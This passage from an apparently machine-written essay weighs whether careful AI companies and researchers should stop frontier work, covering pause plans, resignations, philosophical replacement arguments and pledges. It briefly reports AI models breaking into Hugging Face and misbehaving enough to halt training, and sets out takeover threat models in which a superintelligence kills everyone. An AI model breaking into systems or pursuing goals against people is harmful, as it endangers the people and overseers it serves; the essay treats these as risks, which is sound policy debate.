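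He prefers Plan A. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander says that his first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second choice is for the most alignment-pilled companies to work out a pause among themselves. That second choice is the core of Plan C, which Buterin sets out in four steps:

1. The careful companies race ahead and widen their lead over the others as far as they can.
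2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree to pause. By then there may be only one such company.
3. They turn all their effort to making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies catch up.

Under this plan, a lead gives the careful companies a limited amount of time, which they can use only once. Suppose two careful companies will reach the danger point in 12 and 15 months, and the fastest reckless company will reach it in 21 months whatever the others do.

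| What the careful companies do | Time for alignment work at the danger point |
| --- | --- |
| The first company pauses there, but the second carries on | 3 months, until the second company passes it |
| Both companies pause there | 9 months for the first company, 6 for the second |
| Both stop for six months now, then resume and pause at the danger point | 3 months for the first company, none for the second |
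| Both leave frontier AI for good | None |

A joint pause by the careful companies helps because the lead that matters is then their lead over the nearest developer that keeps going. Stopping today uses up some of that lead, so six months spent studying current models leaves six months less for studying dangerous ones. How much this matters depends on how much of today's research will still apply to later models.

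If both careful companies leave for good, the world reaches the danger point nine months later, but the first company to get there is one that hasn't planned to stop and work on alignment.

### How helping one plan can ruin the other

Plan A requires campaigners to make the public aware of the danger, educate politicians and develop technology that lets countries verify each other's compliance. Plan C requires them to make sure the leading companies take alignment seriously. Alexander infers that much of what helps Plan A can hurt Plan C, and he thinks SURA is a clear case. Mowshowitz doubts that most actual campaigning creates such a sharp conflict.

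Each plank would damage Plan C. If the careful companies stop, they lose their lead. If their alignment researchers resign, a company could reach the third step with nobody left to do the work. If the managers who worry about risk resign, perhaps nobody proposes a pause. If the United States alone bans frontier work, it removes careful American companies along with careless ones.

The part about employees is the most troubling, because it could do damage without stopping anyone. If disapproval didn't stop a company like Anthropic but led some of its most careful staff to leave, the result would be roughly what Karnofsky feared from an honor system.

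Alexander thinks Plan A is worth trying but will probably fail, and that much of the chance of a good outcome therefore lies in Plan C. He and Mowshowitz both consider this his strongest point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that things go well 90% of the time with one and 50% of the time without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%, and 40 of those 58 points come from worlds in which Plan A failed. Now suppose that a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a global pause to 25%, but drives enough careful people out of the industry to cut the 50% to 35%. The overall chance of a good outcome falls to about 49%. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a global pause to about 42%, more than double the original 20%.

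The answer changes if Plan C, in which there is no global pause, has only a 5% chance of going well. The overall chance of a good outcome then starts at 22%. If the campaign again raises the chance of a pause to 25% and cuts Plan C's chance of going well by the same proportion, to 3.5%, the overall chance rises to about 25%. So two people could agree on exactly how SURA would affect the AI companies and still disagree about whether to support it, because one expects far more from those companies than the other.

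Alexander recognises this. In Mowshowitz's summary, he says SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment will almost certainly fail, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence in these conditions is wrong whatever the consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to raise awareness and bring about a pause. Someone who holds the second belief won't be persuaded by a calculation like the one above, because they don't think a better chance of a good outcome would justify taking part.

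Decker also thinks that SURA would hurt Plan A itself, in which case there is no trade-off to weigh. His reason is that a company will listen to warnings about danger only if it believes that the people giving them might sometimes want AI to go well. Otherwise it will treat them like an enemy caught off balance who asks for a ceasefire to regroup. Decker thinks campaigners lose this credibility when they say that no decent person would work for an AI lab.

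That seems a reasonable worry about persuading companies. It applies less to Plan A, which depends mainly on governments, and governments can act without the companies' trust.

### Alexander's analogies

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander says he has nothing against bargaining, but he objects to people proposing, when bargaining fails, to pressure whichever side they think is better into surrendering.

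He thinks both main American parties are bad but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons by treaty, but doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He wishes nobody used Twitter, but doesn't ask honest people to leave it, "because then bad people would dominate the public square".

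The Twitter example is the closest to adverse selection. In the war and nuclear examples, an enemy gains power over the side that gives up, so those examples fit the worry about who ends up in control better than the worry about how carefully developers build AI.

Alexander admits that none of the analogies is perfect. In all four, the better side's participation is much less dangerous than a careful company's might be. An honest person who stays on Twitter doesn't risk destroying it, but a careful company that builds superintelligence could cause the catastrophe itself. Pace's reply depends on this difference.

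### Decker's economic version

Decker also opposes SURA, but his argument depends much less on a plan for the final months. He argues that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford precautions. These precautions include monitoring models more closely during training and delaying when a situation looks risky. He expects companies to take them mostly out of conviction, which suggests that he doesn't think customers will pay for them. That is why companies need market power, which lets them charge more than their costs without losing customers.

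Suppose every company spends $100 to serve a customer, and careful monitoring adds $10. If several companies have equally good models, competition pushes the price down towards $100, and a careful company has to lose either money or customers. If the careful company's model is clearly better and it can charge $130, it can pay for the monitoring and still make a profit. Similarly, a company that is six months ahead can wait two months and still be in front.

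On this view, the leaders' advantage pays for safety throughout, whether or not they ever agree to pause together. But market power only makes precautions affordable, and someone in the company still has to want to spend money on them. A norm that drove such people out could remove the precautions even if the profits remained.

Decker disagrees sharply with Alexander about pausing. He thinks a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead, because AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. Robots can't yet keep an economy running without people, he argues, so an AI wouldn't survive the catastrophe it caused. Training new models also takes so much computing power that he doesn't expect their abilities to surge suddenly. He thinks people will later find a pause now as silly as OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for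 fear of misuse. If he is wrong about the three years, though, the companies could still be saving their lead when a pause is needed.

He also argues that nobody will ever be certain that alignment has been solved, because people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A pause that lasted until researchers were sure would therefore never end. This uncertainty is also a problem for Plan C. With rivals close behind, companies in its third step would release their system without being sure it was safe.

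Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, which encourages readers to apply for jobs there. Decker says his views are entirely independent of the sponsorship, but a company hiring engineers has an interest in AI work staying respectable.

### What has to be true

Alexander's argument needs the careful companies to do quite a lot right. It assumes that:

1. Some companies really are more careful than others, and will stay that way when they are in front and have most to gain.
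2. Their lead over every reckless developer will be long enough for useful work.
3. By racing to build that lead, they don't pull the reckless developers along behind them or bring the danger point much closer.
4. They will recognise the danger point before they pass it.
5. They will then actually pause together. Alexander accepts that they might not.
6. Alignment researchers can make enough progress in the time available.
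7. The safe system, once released, will protect people from unsafe systems that other developers release soon afterwards.
8. Calls to stop will mostly move careful people, and won't make a global pause much more likely.

If the second, fifth or sixth assumption is badly wrong, Plan C offers little hope, so there is little for SURA to ruin. The eighth assumption, by contrast, concerns what campaigners can achieve rather than what companies will do. If calls to stop made a global pause likely enough, SURA could be the better choice even if Plan C were quite promising.

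Decker's version doesn't need the fourth, fifth or seventh assumption, because the leading companies would be taking precautions throughout, not only at the end. But he has to assume that they will use a good part of their advantage for precautions rather than for higher profits or a longer lead.

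## The argument for stopping even if others continue

Some people think that anyone who considers frontier AI too dangerous should stop building it, whatever others do. Most of their arguments are objections to some part of the worry about reckless developers. But one is that people should refuse the work even if someone worse takes over.

### A careful company's superintelligence may be just as deadly

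Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however good its builder's intentions. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that nobody chose and that have little to do with human welfare. They think it would use the world's resources for those goals, and that people would die because they were in the way. They also think extra testing wouldn't save a careful company, because it can safely test a model only while the model is too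 weak to take over. If the model failed once it was strong enough, the company wouldn't get a chance to correct the mistake.

If this argument is right, careful developers would not build AI meaningfully more safely than reckless ones. The world would therefore lose nothing if the careful ones stopped, and it might gain some time.

The argument requires only that careful and reckless developers be about equally likely to fail, not that failure be certain. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023 that help show when this would be true. If making AI safe is easy, even a fairly reckless developer will probably succeed, and if it is impossible, a careful one will fail too. Who builds the system matters most if safety is hard but achievable, because then a few extra months of work could decide the outcome. So people with middling views about alignment should worry more about leaving the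 field to reckless developers than strong optimists or pessimists should.

Pessimists can point to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve it, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure presumably allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by then, so we can't infer from it how dangerous he thinks one would be. A company without a plan may also still be more likely to find one than a company that isn't looking.

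In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence. The three aren't neutral, since they founded Mechanize, the company that sponsored Decker's post, and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. But their objection is still relevant to how confident anyone should be, because nobody has built a superintelligence and the book has to rely heavily on theory and analogy. Anyone who concludes that a careful company's work would make no difference is putting a lot of faith in that kind of reasoning.

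Mowshowitz respects the pessimists' arguments but isn't fully convinced. He thinks alignment under Plan C, Alexander's fallback, might be nearly hopeless, or it might be difficult but quite achievable. He also thinks building superintelligence could end in disaster even if someone solves alignment.

A careful company might also refuse to finish building its AI. Anthropic says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Even if every company would fail at alignment, one that notices this and stops is less dangerous than one that doesn't. But stopping would prevent the catastrophe only if the other developers stopped too, or if the company's warning persuaded governments to stop them.

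### Each responsible newcomer added a competitor

Of the four top companies that Martin named, three exist partly because their founders distrusted a developer that was already there.

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 because they wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading companies, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, became one of its fiercest critics. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and the same year he launched xAI, promising an AI that would seek the truth. Ilya Sutskever also left OpenAI, in 2024, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

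Each of these founders hoped to offer a better alternative to a rival, but none put that rival out of business, so each new company added a competitor to the race.

The making of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows how a safety-minded developer can speed up the others. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead, and proposed using all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to supply. At the time, a model that took a few dozen chips counted as large.

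After OpenAI gained its lead, other developers saw what scale could do. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, that researchers at Meta pressed their managers to do the same, and that interest grew in China. She also concludes that no other company or investor was willing to invest heavily in scaling until OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was much like the first step of Plan C, and it suggests that a lead is hard to keep when others can see what worked for the leader.

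Still, somebody else would probably have built such models eventually. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and had plenty of chips and money. Hao's evidence suggests only that large language models would have arrived later without OpenAI. Anthropic's restraint also caused little delay. It kept its first Claude model private in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

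Closing an AI company would not undo all the effects of founding it. A new company attracts more investors and gives its rivals another model to compete with. When an established company closes, its rivals keep what they learned from it and can hire its staff. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be competing with one another. The founding history is therefore good evidence against starting the next responsible AI company, but much weaker evidence for closing the existing ones.

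### Every developer can call itself the careful one

Any developer can say that someone worse would take over if it stopped. OpenAI could say it about Google, Anthropic about OpenAI, and a Chinese company about all the American ones. If sincerely believing this is enough to justify continuing, then nearly every developer is justified in continuing, and none will stop.

Vitalik Buterin bases much of his reply to Alexander on this point. He judges a way of acting by what would happen if everyone treated each other that way, an idea he connects to the Golden Rule and to Kant. He also cites Alexander's own essay from the 2010s, "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", which distinguishes asymmetric weapons, which are stronger in the hands of people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric because people with the truth on their side can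 present better evidence, while violence is symmetric. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of what Alexander used to recommend, because a long lead in AI would give its owner power whether or not the owner deserved it.

Buterin compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander sounds wise and conscientious by comparison, but writes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous and that the good guys should therefore build it first. He blames a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who he believes have gone from wanting large coalitions to wanting small ones. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

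The comparison leaves out important differences. Under Plan C, the careful companies pause together near the danger point and use their lead to work on safety, which a company that only wanted to dominate would have no reason to do. Alexander would also much prefer a pause that included everyone.

But Buterin's point looks stronger from a rival's position. Until the pause begins, a company following Plan C raises money, buys chips and tries to pull further ahead, just as a company seeking dominance would. Its rivals can't see its intentions, so they have the same reason to speed up in either case.

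The test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same also has a weakness. If every developer refused to build dangerous AI, nobody would build it. But the worry about reckless developers is that some won't refuse, and the test doesn't help decide what to do about them.

A developer might also propose a narrower rule, such as continuing only while outsiders can verify that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it. Every developer could follow that rule, and it would probably stop several of them. The excuse that less careful companies would take over may be true of one company even if a dozen others misuse it. That company would have to show how much time or revenue it had given up.

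### Taking part may be wrong whatever others do

Philosophers debated the replacement argument long before anyone applied it to AI companies. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973).

George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with much more zeal. He admits that this is part of why he wants George to take the job.

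A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams wrote that many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer. In his view, utilitarianism neglects the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George would have to set aside convictions central to his life because of what another chemist would do in his place, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

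Everything that the worry about reckless developers assumes is true in Williams's example. George, the careful person, steps aside, a worse one takes over and the results are worse, but he may still be right to refuse.

The argument gives only limited support to a general norm, though, because it supports refusal by people who already object to the work but gives other engineers no reason to refuse. Williams also didn't think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. Someone who believes that their work at a careful AI company makes human extinction less likely might reasonably think they are more like Jim than George.

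An AI company's position also differs from George's in a way that favours stopping. George's laboratory has only one post, so by taking it he keeps the zealous chemist out. He also does good by working slowly. A careful AI company doesn't keep anyone out, as the founding of Anthropic and xAI showed, and it can't work slowly for long without falling behind the frontier. An individual researcher is a bit more like George, because a company might fill the vacancy with someone less worried. But a researcher who is good at making models more capable still speeds the company up.

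Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who develops chemical weapons because someone equally good at the work would otherwise do so. Another is Britain selling arms to South Africa on the grounds that some other country would if it didn't.

Glover rejects the argument people sometimes make that their own contribution is too small to make a difference. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover thinks it would be absurd to call the second raid innocent. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of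 the harm to each villager. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 engineers together brought a dangerous system forward by a year, each would be responsible for almost nine hours of it.

That doesn't settle the case where someone else would take the engineer's place. Here Glover looks for less direct effects, such as the example a refusal sets for other people. If refusing still does no good after all of those are counted, he doubts that it is worth refusing just to avoid taking part. He would presumably be even more doubtful if the replacement were worse, as in George's case. Glover is therefore less useful than Williams to someone who wants to refuse on principle, but he shows why a refusal's effect on other people matters so much.

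In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak, a software designer, describes hearing this excuse from people he knows when he wondered whether to build reading tools that use AI. One told him "you're just not that important" and said any acceleration he caused would be imperceptible. He agreed about his direct effect, but many young designers look up to him, and he thought his example might change what they chose to build. The tools he had in mind were nothing like frontier models, but a well-known researcher who joins or leaves a frontier company might well influence more people than he would.

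Pace argues that Alexander's analogies make taking part look too harmless. Alexander had compared it to voting for the lesser evil or staying on Twitter. Pace offers four cases in which the better side is building the same dangerous thing as the worse one:

- Drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government. A citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy.
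- Any country that fires more than 100 nuclear weapons will cause human extinction. Badistan is building enough to threaten this and seize power, so Thirdistan races to make the same threat first.
- A social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to make safe once everyone has joined.
- A company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device like its rival's, because its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

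In each case he asks whether the second group deserves support or the same condemnation as the first. In the first two, however, he supposes that the government has the power to deal with both groups and has defeated the worse one before it has to judge the better one. Alexander is asking what people should do while the worse group is still racing and nobody can stop it.

The social network is a closer comparison. Whether anyone should join the competitor depends on whether its owners could make it safe in time, and people disagree about the same question with Plan C. In his reply to Buterin, Alexander complained that critics just keep asking, with more and more exclamation marks, why people who oppose the doom machine are building it. In the fourth case, Pace tries to show that this question is reasonable.

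### Leaving can change what other people believe

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", and he said he was leaving the industry.

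Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc points out that he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own to develop such systems. In effect, he rejected the worry about reckless developers as a reason to stay.

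Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reported, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his estimate of more than 10%, though he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described "shock waves" that had spread far beyond the AI industry.

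Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Amodei, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders had all said within about a week that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, including office space and company laptops, whether or not other companies did the same. Altman said OpenAI would follow, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

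Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the resignation to a match dropped on ground that had already dried out, which suggests that it did not cause all of this by itself. People had been warning about AI for years, but few outside their own community noticed. By September 2026 the public had heard about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face and about the company's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

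Good publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects he also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the news. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert doesn't think this amounted to a mass political campaign, and he believes nobody, including Coxon, expected the posts to spread so far.

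Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so he already wanted a way to slow the industry down before the resignation. The resignation may help to explain why he and his rivals all spoke up in the same week, and it probably affected how many people were listening.

Researchers had left both companies over safety in earlier years without causing anything similar. Anyone who cites Coxon as proof that resigning works is picking the most successful case. A researcher considering quitting can probably expect a much smaller reaction.

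The pacing that the leaders proposed was also fairly modest, and Altman said explicitly that it didn't mean stopping. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that outside auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled and published the details. In the week after Coxon's resignation, AI leaders' statements changed much more clearly than their pace of development.

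Coxon's resignation did little harm to Anthropic's safety work. He had been working on making models more capable, so the alignment teams kept all their staff. Hubinger's departure would have been a much bigger loss to safety work.

Hubinger gave the figure of more than 10% and kept his job, which suggests that people can change opinions without leaving. A year earlier, Buteau and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, had recommended something similar to people who join AI companies to make them safer but would prefer a ban on AGI. They argued that these people should say publicly that a saner world would coordinate not to build dangerous AI until someone knew how to do it safely. These people could add that they would cooperate if enough others did.

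This would let a company keep its careful staff while the public heard their warnings. But employees who stay may be less convincing. Fortune notes that sceptics have dismissed the companies' own warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon insisted that his posts weren't a marketing stunt, and giving up his job made that easier to believe. Hubinger's estimate might also have attracted far less attention if he hadn't been replying to someone who had just quit.

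### Racing without a good reason to race

People who think restraint is futile often point out that developers are racing and won't stop. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that this doesn't show racing is in their interest. A group of chess champions might play very aggressively at an event where all the prizes go to the best checkers players, but they would have no good reason to play chess there.

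Her main image is of several cities, each hauling a giant wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling in horses isn't enough to show that any city should want the biggest one in its own square.

Grace thinks people use the race to excuse seriously harming others and giving up on coordination. Both excuses depend on the incentives actually favouring speed. If a rival is wrong about its own interests, evidence might stop it even if disapproval wouldn't. That would undermine the premise that reckless developers won't comply, because even developers who don't care about disapproval presumably don't want to die.

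But developers act on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is. Those who most underestimate the danger will probably be the last to stop, and they are the most important to persuade. The Trojan horse analogy is also misleading because soldiers hidden in a horse mainly threaten the city that takes it in, while a superintelligence could kill people everywhere. A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless can't make itself safe by stopping, so it has a weaker selfish reason to stop than a city has to refuse the horse.

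Grace had made a different complaint in an earlier essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In technical alignment, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", but people treat the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. She doubted that slowing down was much harder than the alternative, which is to design acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and to do so before anyone else builds dangerous ones. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a global pause unrealistic but relies on Plan C, which requires both a pause among competitors and very fast progress on alignment. Her argument supports working hard to slow everyone down, but it doesn't settle whether stopping alone is a good way to do that.

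### How many people would have to leave

Mowshowitz answers Alexander's case against SURA claim by claim. He concedes a good deal and thinks the two of them differ less in practice than it may first appear.

| Alexander's claim, as Mowshowitz summarises it | Mowshowitz's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Many actions that help a global pause hurt Plan C | True in general, but often false of the specific actions people have in mind; raising public awareness and convincing companies about alignment help both |
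| SURA is one of the actions that hurt Plan C | Yes, if people carried it out in full; a little more of it could help or hurt |
| A global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C | True, given how uncertain everything is |
| The right strategy is to support a pause and also prepare for Plan C | True for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group |
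| SURA wrecks Plan C to improve the chance of a pause | Extreme versions might hurt Plan C; reasonable ones probably help it |
| SURA makes sense only to people who hold certain beliefs, such as that alignment is almost hopeless | These are key arguments for it, but it could be right even if all of them were false |

Mowshowitz also thinks people who quit major AI companies while raising the alarm obviously do some good. He starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

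Much of the disagreement depends on how many alignment researchers leave the careful companies. If all of them did, there would be nobody to carry out Plan C, as Mowshowitz accepts. If one in twenty left and explained why, the companies could still do most of their safety work, and governments might pay more attention. The first few resignations probably attract the most publicity and the last few would do the most damage, so someone could share Alexander's fear of everybody leaving and still want more people to leave now.

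A norm is a crude way to get a few people to leave, because it applies equally to everyone who accepts it. Its supporters could reduce the damage by disapproving only of people who make models more capable and exempting those who work on alignment, but the version Alexander attacks has no such exemption.

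## Pauses that depend on what others do

Some people accept that a careful company shouldn't leave the frontier to others permanently, but think it could pause to see whether other developers do the same. A pause is conditional if it starts or continues only when other developers pause too. A company can stop first and resume if nobody joins it, or it can promise to stop once the others do.

### Irving's limited pause

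Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends stopping first. He thinks Alexander's case against SURA does not work against a pause of this kind, and he describes how a leading company, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, might carry one out.

The company announces that it has stopped capability research. The pause might cover only frontier training runs, or also the small experiments that make later models better. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which Irving thinks is much easier than agreeing on a definition with the whole industry. It also says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time. It moves staff who worked on capabilities to alignment or products. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

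This kind of pause answers several of Alexander's objections. The company loses some of its lead but stays at the frontier, because it can resume training. It keeps the alignment researchers whom Plan C needs, gives them more colleagues, and can keep earning money. In Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause explains that people could go on using existing models while developers slowed the training of new ones.

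The staffing plan looks like the most fragile part. Some people who joined to make models more capable won't want to study alignment, and rivals would gladly hire them. Product work can also make models more capable, for instance by teaching them to carry out longer office tasks, so a company could continue much of its capability research as product work without technically breaking its pause.

### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

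Irving thinks a promise to pause only if others do is no easier to obtain than an outright pause. It seems easier because a company could carry on if its rivals did, so any company willing to stop outright should also be willing to make the promise. But to keep it, managers would have to decide whether their rivals had really paused, and perhaps what those rivals were likely to do next, and companies don't tend to act on evidence that ambiguous.

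A rival might cancel its largest training run but continue small experiments and keep improving a model it has already trained. Managers could disagree about whether the rival has paused or is only pretending to. Anthropic has said that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which of its own conditional commitments apply.

The stops that companies have made support Irving's view. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 after their own models misbehaved. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted this delay. In each case, the managers acted on what they knew about their own company.

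### What a limited pause costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

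The two men are measuring different things. Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late, which matters commercially. But its research continued during the delay, so the training, once it starts, can use whatever the researchers learned in the meantime. Irving leaves open whether a company should stop only its frontier training or its small-scale research too, and this choice probably matters more than the length of the pause. If the company stopped the research too, it would lose more of its lead but gain much more time.

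In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley explained why a company might ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. It would then expect dropping out to make a good outcome less likely.

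A limited pause looks better on the same figures. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the company has an even chance of getting there first and that a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points.

| What the company does | Its chance of being first if nobody follows | Cost if nobody follows | How likely others must be to follow for it to be worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
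| Leaves for good | Falls from 50% to 0% | 10 points | 50% |
| Pauses for a few months | Falls from 50% to 40% | 2 points | About 17% |

So a company could reasonably reject SURA and still try a limited pause. But the comparison assumes that, if others join, a pause is worth as much as a permanent stop.

### Whether anyone would follow

A rival that knows the pause will end in three months can keep working, gain up to three months on the company that paused, and then race as before. A permanent stop wouldn't put more pressure on the rival, because it could carry on with one fewer competitor. Some rivals have a reason to join if they expect the first company to resume unless they stop too, because they would prefer a joint pause to a continued race. Neither kind of pause would persuade a rival that prefers to race, and Karnofsky believes that some companies close to the frontier do.

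*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, an online essay, works through a race between two developers. The first to reach superintelligence either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. A longer pause makes the second outcome less likely. The essay argues that the developer in second place should pause first if four conditions hold:

- It can't catch up if both continue at their current speeds.
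- The leader won't slow down enough to let it overtake.
- It would rather lose to the leader than have an AI take over.
- Second place is worth nothing.

Pausing can make sense for this developer even if it doesn't expect the leader to follow. If there is a 20% chance that the leader will, and the leader's pause would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, then pausing cuts the risk by 2 points on average. The developer gives up only a race it was going to lose anyway. The leader can then pause too without losing its lead, provided it would know if the other developer resumed and the other could not catch up, even through an unexpected breakthrough.

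Irving wants a leading company to stop first, but then the second condition would no longer hold, because the company in second place would have a new chance of winning and a reason to keep going. The other conditions don't fit the end of 2026 very well either. The leading companies are close enough to overtake each other, and investors value both OpenAI and Anthropic at around a trillion dollars, so second place is worth a great deal. With more than two developers, everyone behind the leader would have to stop. The essay recommends pausing from behind only in more desperate races and warns that doing so in other races could make things worse.

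A limited pause might therefore influence governments more than it influences rivals. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its next model is dangerous is more believable than one that publishes an essay about danger. But legislatures usually take longer than a few months to act, so the company might have to resume before it knew whether the pause had worked.

### A pledge for employees

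Researchers face a similar problem, since one who quits alone gives up a job and the company may hire someone else. A proposal from May 2026 would have researchers pledge to walk out once enough of their colleagues had made the same pledge.

Suppose a company has 200 researchers working on capabilities, and their pledge to quit takes effect at 100 signatures. If only 60 people sign, nobody leaves, so the first to sign don't risk losing their jobs for nothing. If 100 sign, the company loses half the team at once and can't quickly replace it. Each signature also encourages others to sign, because it shows them that a walkout is more likely and that colleagues share their doubts.

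The threshold means early signatories won't have to leave alone, but their employer could still punish them if it found out they had signed. An independent organisation could keep the names secret and publish only the count. But nobody could force signatories to leave once the threshold was reached, and a company could offer a lot of money to anyone who stayed.

How the organisers count signatures matters too. If each company had its own count, the company with the most worried staff would probably reach the threshold first. The walkout would then affect only the most careful developer, which is what people fear from a norm. The organisers could avoid this by requiring enough signatures at every leading company before anyone left, but then the staff of the least worried company could prevent the walkout by not signing.

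### The first calls for pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. Unlike Irving's pause, it doesn't require anyone to go first if all developers accept the same limits.

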